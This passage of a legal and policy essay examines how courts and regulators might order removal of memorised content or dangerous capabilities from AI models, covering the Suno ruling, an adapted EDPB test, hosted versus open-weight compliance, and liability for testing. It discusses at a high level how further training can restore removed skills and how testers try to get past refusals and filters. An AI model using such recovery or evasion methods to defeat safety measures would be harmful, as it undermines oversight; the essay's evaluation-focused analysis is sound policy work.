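Several of these powers can apply to a single model. Suppose someone fine-tunes a small image model on 3,000 private photographs from a hacked account and sells it as a nudification app. A victim could demand erasure by showing that the model reproduces her photographs. A regulator with powers like the FTC's could order the model's destruction because the seller trained it on stolen pictures. The AI Act's ban would apply because of the app's purpose. The Act's systemic-risk power would probably not apply, because a small image model is far less capable than the most advanced models.

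Each legal ground also has a different weakness. Deleting a model because of unlawful training does not stop the company from building an equally capable one with lawful data. An order about harmful outputs leaves the capability in place for anyone who steals the weights or gets past the safeguards. A capability threshold addresses the danger most directly but is the hardest to define, and whether a model is found to meet it depends on how much effort the testers make.

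### What follows from a finding about storage

The following conclusions are my inferences from the storage rulings and opinions, which do not state them in this form.

If the weights contain unlawful content, an output filter may not end the breach, because the content is still in the file. A filter might still defeat part of a claim. According to Conventus Law, the Munich court held Suno directly liable for offering its model because the model had memorised the songs and they emerged from open-ended prompts. The court relied on both reasons together, so a filter that blocked the songs in response to such prompts might remove that liability. It would not affect the separate finding that the memorised songs are unlawful copies on Suno's servers.

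Anyone who holds a copy of an open-weight model could also be infringing copyright. A German company that downloads a model containing a protected song makes another copy of the song, even if it uses the model only to sort invoices. Under German copyright law, a court can issue an injunction against an infringer who was not at fault, but damages require intent or negligence. The company might therefore have to delete the file without owing damages.

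If a model's weights do not contain the content, a reliable filter may be enough to comply with a removal order. This may be the case when a model invents a criminal conviction for a person named Anna Lindqvist.

The Commission's power over systemic risk depends on what a model can do, not on which documents it contains. A ruling that a model does or does not contain its training data therefore doesn't decide whether a safety law can require the removal of a skill.

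The Munich court similarly kept the two areas of law apart. Suno had argued that its compliance with the AI Act justified its use of the songs. According to Conventus Law, the court replied that compliance with the Act and compliance with copyright law are strictly separate. This separation presumably works in both directions, so winning a copyright case should not protect a developer from a request under the AI Act.

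Child sexual abuse material is the main exception, because the stored content is itself dangerous. British law has long defined an indecent photograph of a child to include electronic data that someone can convert into one. If a court took the Munich view of memorisation, an image model that had memorised such a photograph might meet this definition, and anyone who knowingly kept the model might be committing an offence. In 2023, Stanford researchers found links to more than a thousand confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, but this does not show that any model memorised one of the images.

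### Whether the EDPB's test could show that a capability is gone

A law that requires developers to remove a capability needs a test for whether they have done so. The EDPB's test for anonymous models could be a starting point. Adapted to capabilities, it might treat a capability as removed if there is only an insignificant likelihood that someone could get the model to perform the relevant tasks, using all the means reasonably likely to be used.

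This test has advantages over checking whether a chatbot refuses. The EDPB's factors, such as access, cost and improving technology, matter for capabilities too. The test also covers people who were never meant to have the model, so a company that relies on keeping its weights secret would have to show that it protects them from theft.

Cost is an especially useful measure because it gives testers a specific question to investigate. If each of the two graphics processors rented for $3 an hour, a 17-hour attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models would cost about $100, so an attacker could plainly afford the computing power. An authority would also have to decide how much it would cost an attacker to find suitable papers to train on.

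The main objection is that further training gives better evidence of a stored fact than of an existing skill. If testers train a model on unrelated text and it then reveals Anna's medical treatment, the treatment must have been in the weights, because the testers didn't supply it. If they train a model on papers about hacking and it becomes good at hacking, the skill may have come from the papers. Read literally, the adapted test would fail almost every capable open-weight model, because a determined person can teach such a model nearly anything.

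The comparison with a clean model in the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation suggests a partial solution. Testers could measure how much training the treated model needs to reach a given level of skill, and compare it with a similar model that never learned the subject:

R = C_treated / C_clean

Here C is the amount of training data, or the cost, needed to reach that level. If R is close to 1, the treated model gives an attacker almost no head start. In Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, the model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 13 million tokens, and the strictly filtered model needed 92 million. Taking the filtered model as the clean one, R is about 0.14, so RMU left most of the head start.

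R is only a partial answer. Building a clean model for comparison is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues' own models later showed that rearranging the weights can slow down retraining, so a developer could raise R without removing anything. R also measures only whether the developer has removed what the model learned, not whether the model is safe, since a clean model may itself be easy to turn into a dangerous one.

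A further objection is that capabilities come in degrees. A model that writes a working attack in 1% of attempts may look safe, but an attacker who can check the results automatically can simply keep trying. With 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An "insignificant" likelihood would therefore require an extremely low success rate on tasks like these, perhaps lower than any useful programming model can achieve. The problem is smaller where checking answers is slow and expensive, as it would be for someone testing 200 proposed recipes for a poison.

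Lawful users also need many of the same skills. Erasing Anna's medical history takes nothing of value from other users, but a model that can't find software flaws can't help anyone fix them. The EDPB's test doesn't account for this loss, because a model's usefulness doesn't affect whether it is anonymous. Competing interests are weighed under other parts of the GDPR, but whoever sets the pass mark for a capability test has to weigh them when setting it.

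I would therefore keep the EDPB's way of deciding which means to consider and drop its threshold. Testers would use the list of means to judge how hard to try. The authority should set the acceptable level of performance as a number for a particular set of tasks, after considering the harm and the lawful uses.

### One order against two models

Suppose the Commission is concerned about two equally capable models. Given three attempts at each of 200 recently disclosed software flaws, each model can write working attacks for 80% of them. One model runs only on its developer's servers, and the other is open-weight. The Commission requests that, within 90 days, members of the public be unable to get working attacks for more than 20% of the flaws from either model by any means costing up to $10,000.

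The developer of the hosted model can comply without removing the skill. It trains the model to refuse, filters requests and answers, and gives full access only to security professionals whose identity it has checked. Testers with ordinary accounts then spend $10,000 trying to get around the safeguards. If they reach only 12%, the developer passes, although the weights could still score 80%. The developer would also have to show that outsiders are unlikely to obtain the weights, because the test result would mean little if they did.

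A filter would mostly block legitimate users. If the service receives a million lawful security questions and 1,000 malicious ones each week, a filter that stops 95% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the lawful ones would block 950 malicious questions and 20,000 lawful ones. More than 95% of the blocked questions would be lawful. Verified access reduces the number of lawful questions blocked, which is a good reason to prefer it to a filter that treats everyone alike.

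The developer of the open-weight model can't rely on a filter, so it has to change the weights. It trains a new version without security data and with much less coding practice. The new version scores 18% as released, but testers spend $10,000 on further training and raise its score to 60%, which is over the limit. If a clean model given the same training reaches 55%, most of the recovered skill came from the testers' training. In that case, the developer has removed nearly everything it could and still can't meet the limit. Its remaining options are to keep the weights private or to persuade the Commission that the limit is too strict.

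The developer can stop distributing the old version, but people who downloaded it still have the full 80%. The Commission's request binds only the provider, and most downloaders are not providers. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Someone who spends $10,000 on further training would fall far below that threshold.

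A sensible order would also specify how certain the result has to be. A model with a true success rate of 20% would score between about 14% and 26% in 19 out of 20 tests with 200 independent tasks each. A score of 23% is therefore weak evidence that a model has breached a 20% limit. Larger tests would narrow this range, but each new flaw takes work to prepare, and old ones lose their value once developers train on them.

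### When removal would be proportionate

The example suggests that withdrawal should rarely be the first response to a dangerous capability in a hosted model. The developer can add safeguards, the Commission can test them and ask for better ones, and security professionals can keep a tool they need. Withdrawal is easier to justify if safeguards repeatedly fail or the possible harm is catastrophic.

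A regulator has few options once an open-weight model is published, which is an argument for testing models and insisting on stricter limits before release. But blocking publication would also hurt the researchers, small companies and defenders who use open weights, and it achieves little if equally capable models are already available. Moonshot defended Kimi K3.1 Pro partly on that ground. A regulator should at least compare the model with what attackers can already get, although each developer in turn could use that comparison to excuse a small increase in capability.

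Courts usually need to strike a different balance for stored content than for capabilities. A songwriter can accept a licence fee for past and future copies, so a court can often leave the weights alone. The victims of an attack on a hospital's computers have no such agreement with the developer. But a memorised song is a definite infringement that has already happened, whereas a capability may never lead to harm. That uncertainty is a reason to require better evidence before ordering a capability's removal, particularly if the order would affect millions of lawful users.

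### Liability as a reason not to test

Liability for memorised content could discourage developers from looking for it. A developer that tests its own model and extracts 1,000 copyrighted books has produced evidence for the books' owners to use in court. After *Suno*, one matching output per work may be enough evidence in Munich. In the United States, statutory damages can reach $30,000 per work for ordinary infringement and $150,000 for wilful infringement. Internal test results might help claimants prove wilfulness by showing that the developer knew what its model contained and kept distributing it, which could raise the maximum for those 1,000 books from $30 million to $150 million.

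Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to adopt the functional test, which could make this worse because a developer would benefit when nobody finds an easy way to extract a work.

Other rules encourage or require developers to test their models. Under the GDPR, a company that can't document that its model is anonymous risks a finding that it has breached its duty of accountability. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. Refusing to test also gives little protection when outsiders can run tests themselves. GEMA needed only an ordinary user's access and 338 prompts to make its case against Suno. Not testing protects a developer better if its model is closed and the works in it are obscure, because few outsiders would think to look for them.

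The problem is more serious for child sexual abuse images, because a tester who generates one may have committed a crime. The recitals to the EU's ban allow for testing whether a system complies, but only where national law recognises a defence for people with a legitimate reason to handle such material. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers, including AI companies and child protection organisations, check whether models can generate these images without breaking the law themselves.

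Copyright law could offer similar protection without giving up the rule that memorised works are copies. A legislature could stop claimants from using a developer's own tests to prove wilful infringement, provided the developer reports the results to a regulator and promptly tries to fix the problem. Authors could still obtain an injunction and ordinary damages. I think the worry about testing is a good argument for limiting penalties this way, but not a reason to deny that the weights contain a work that someone can extract from them.
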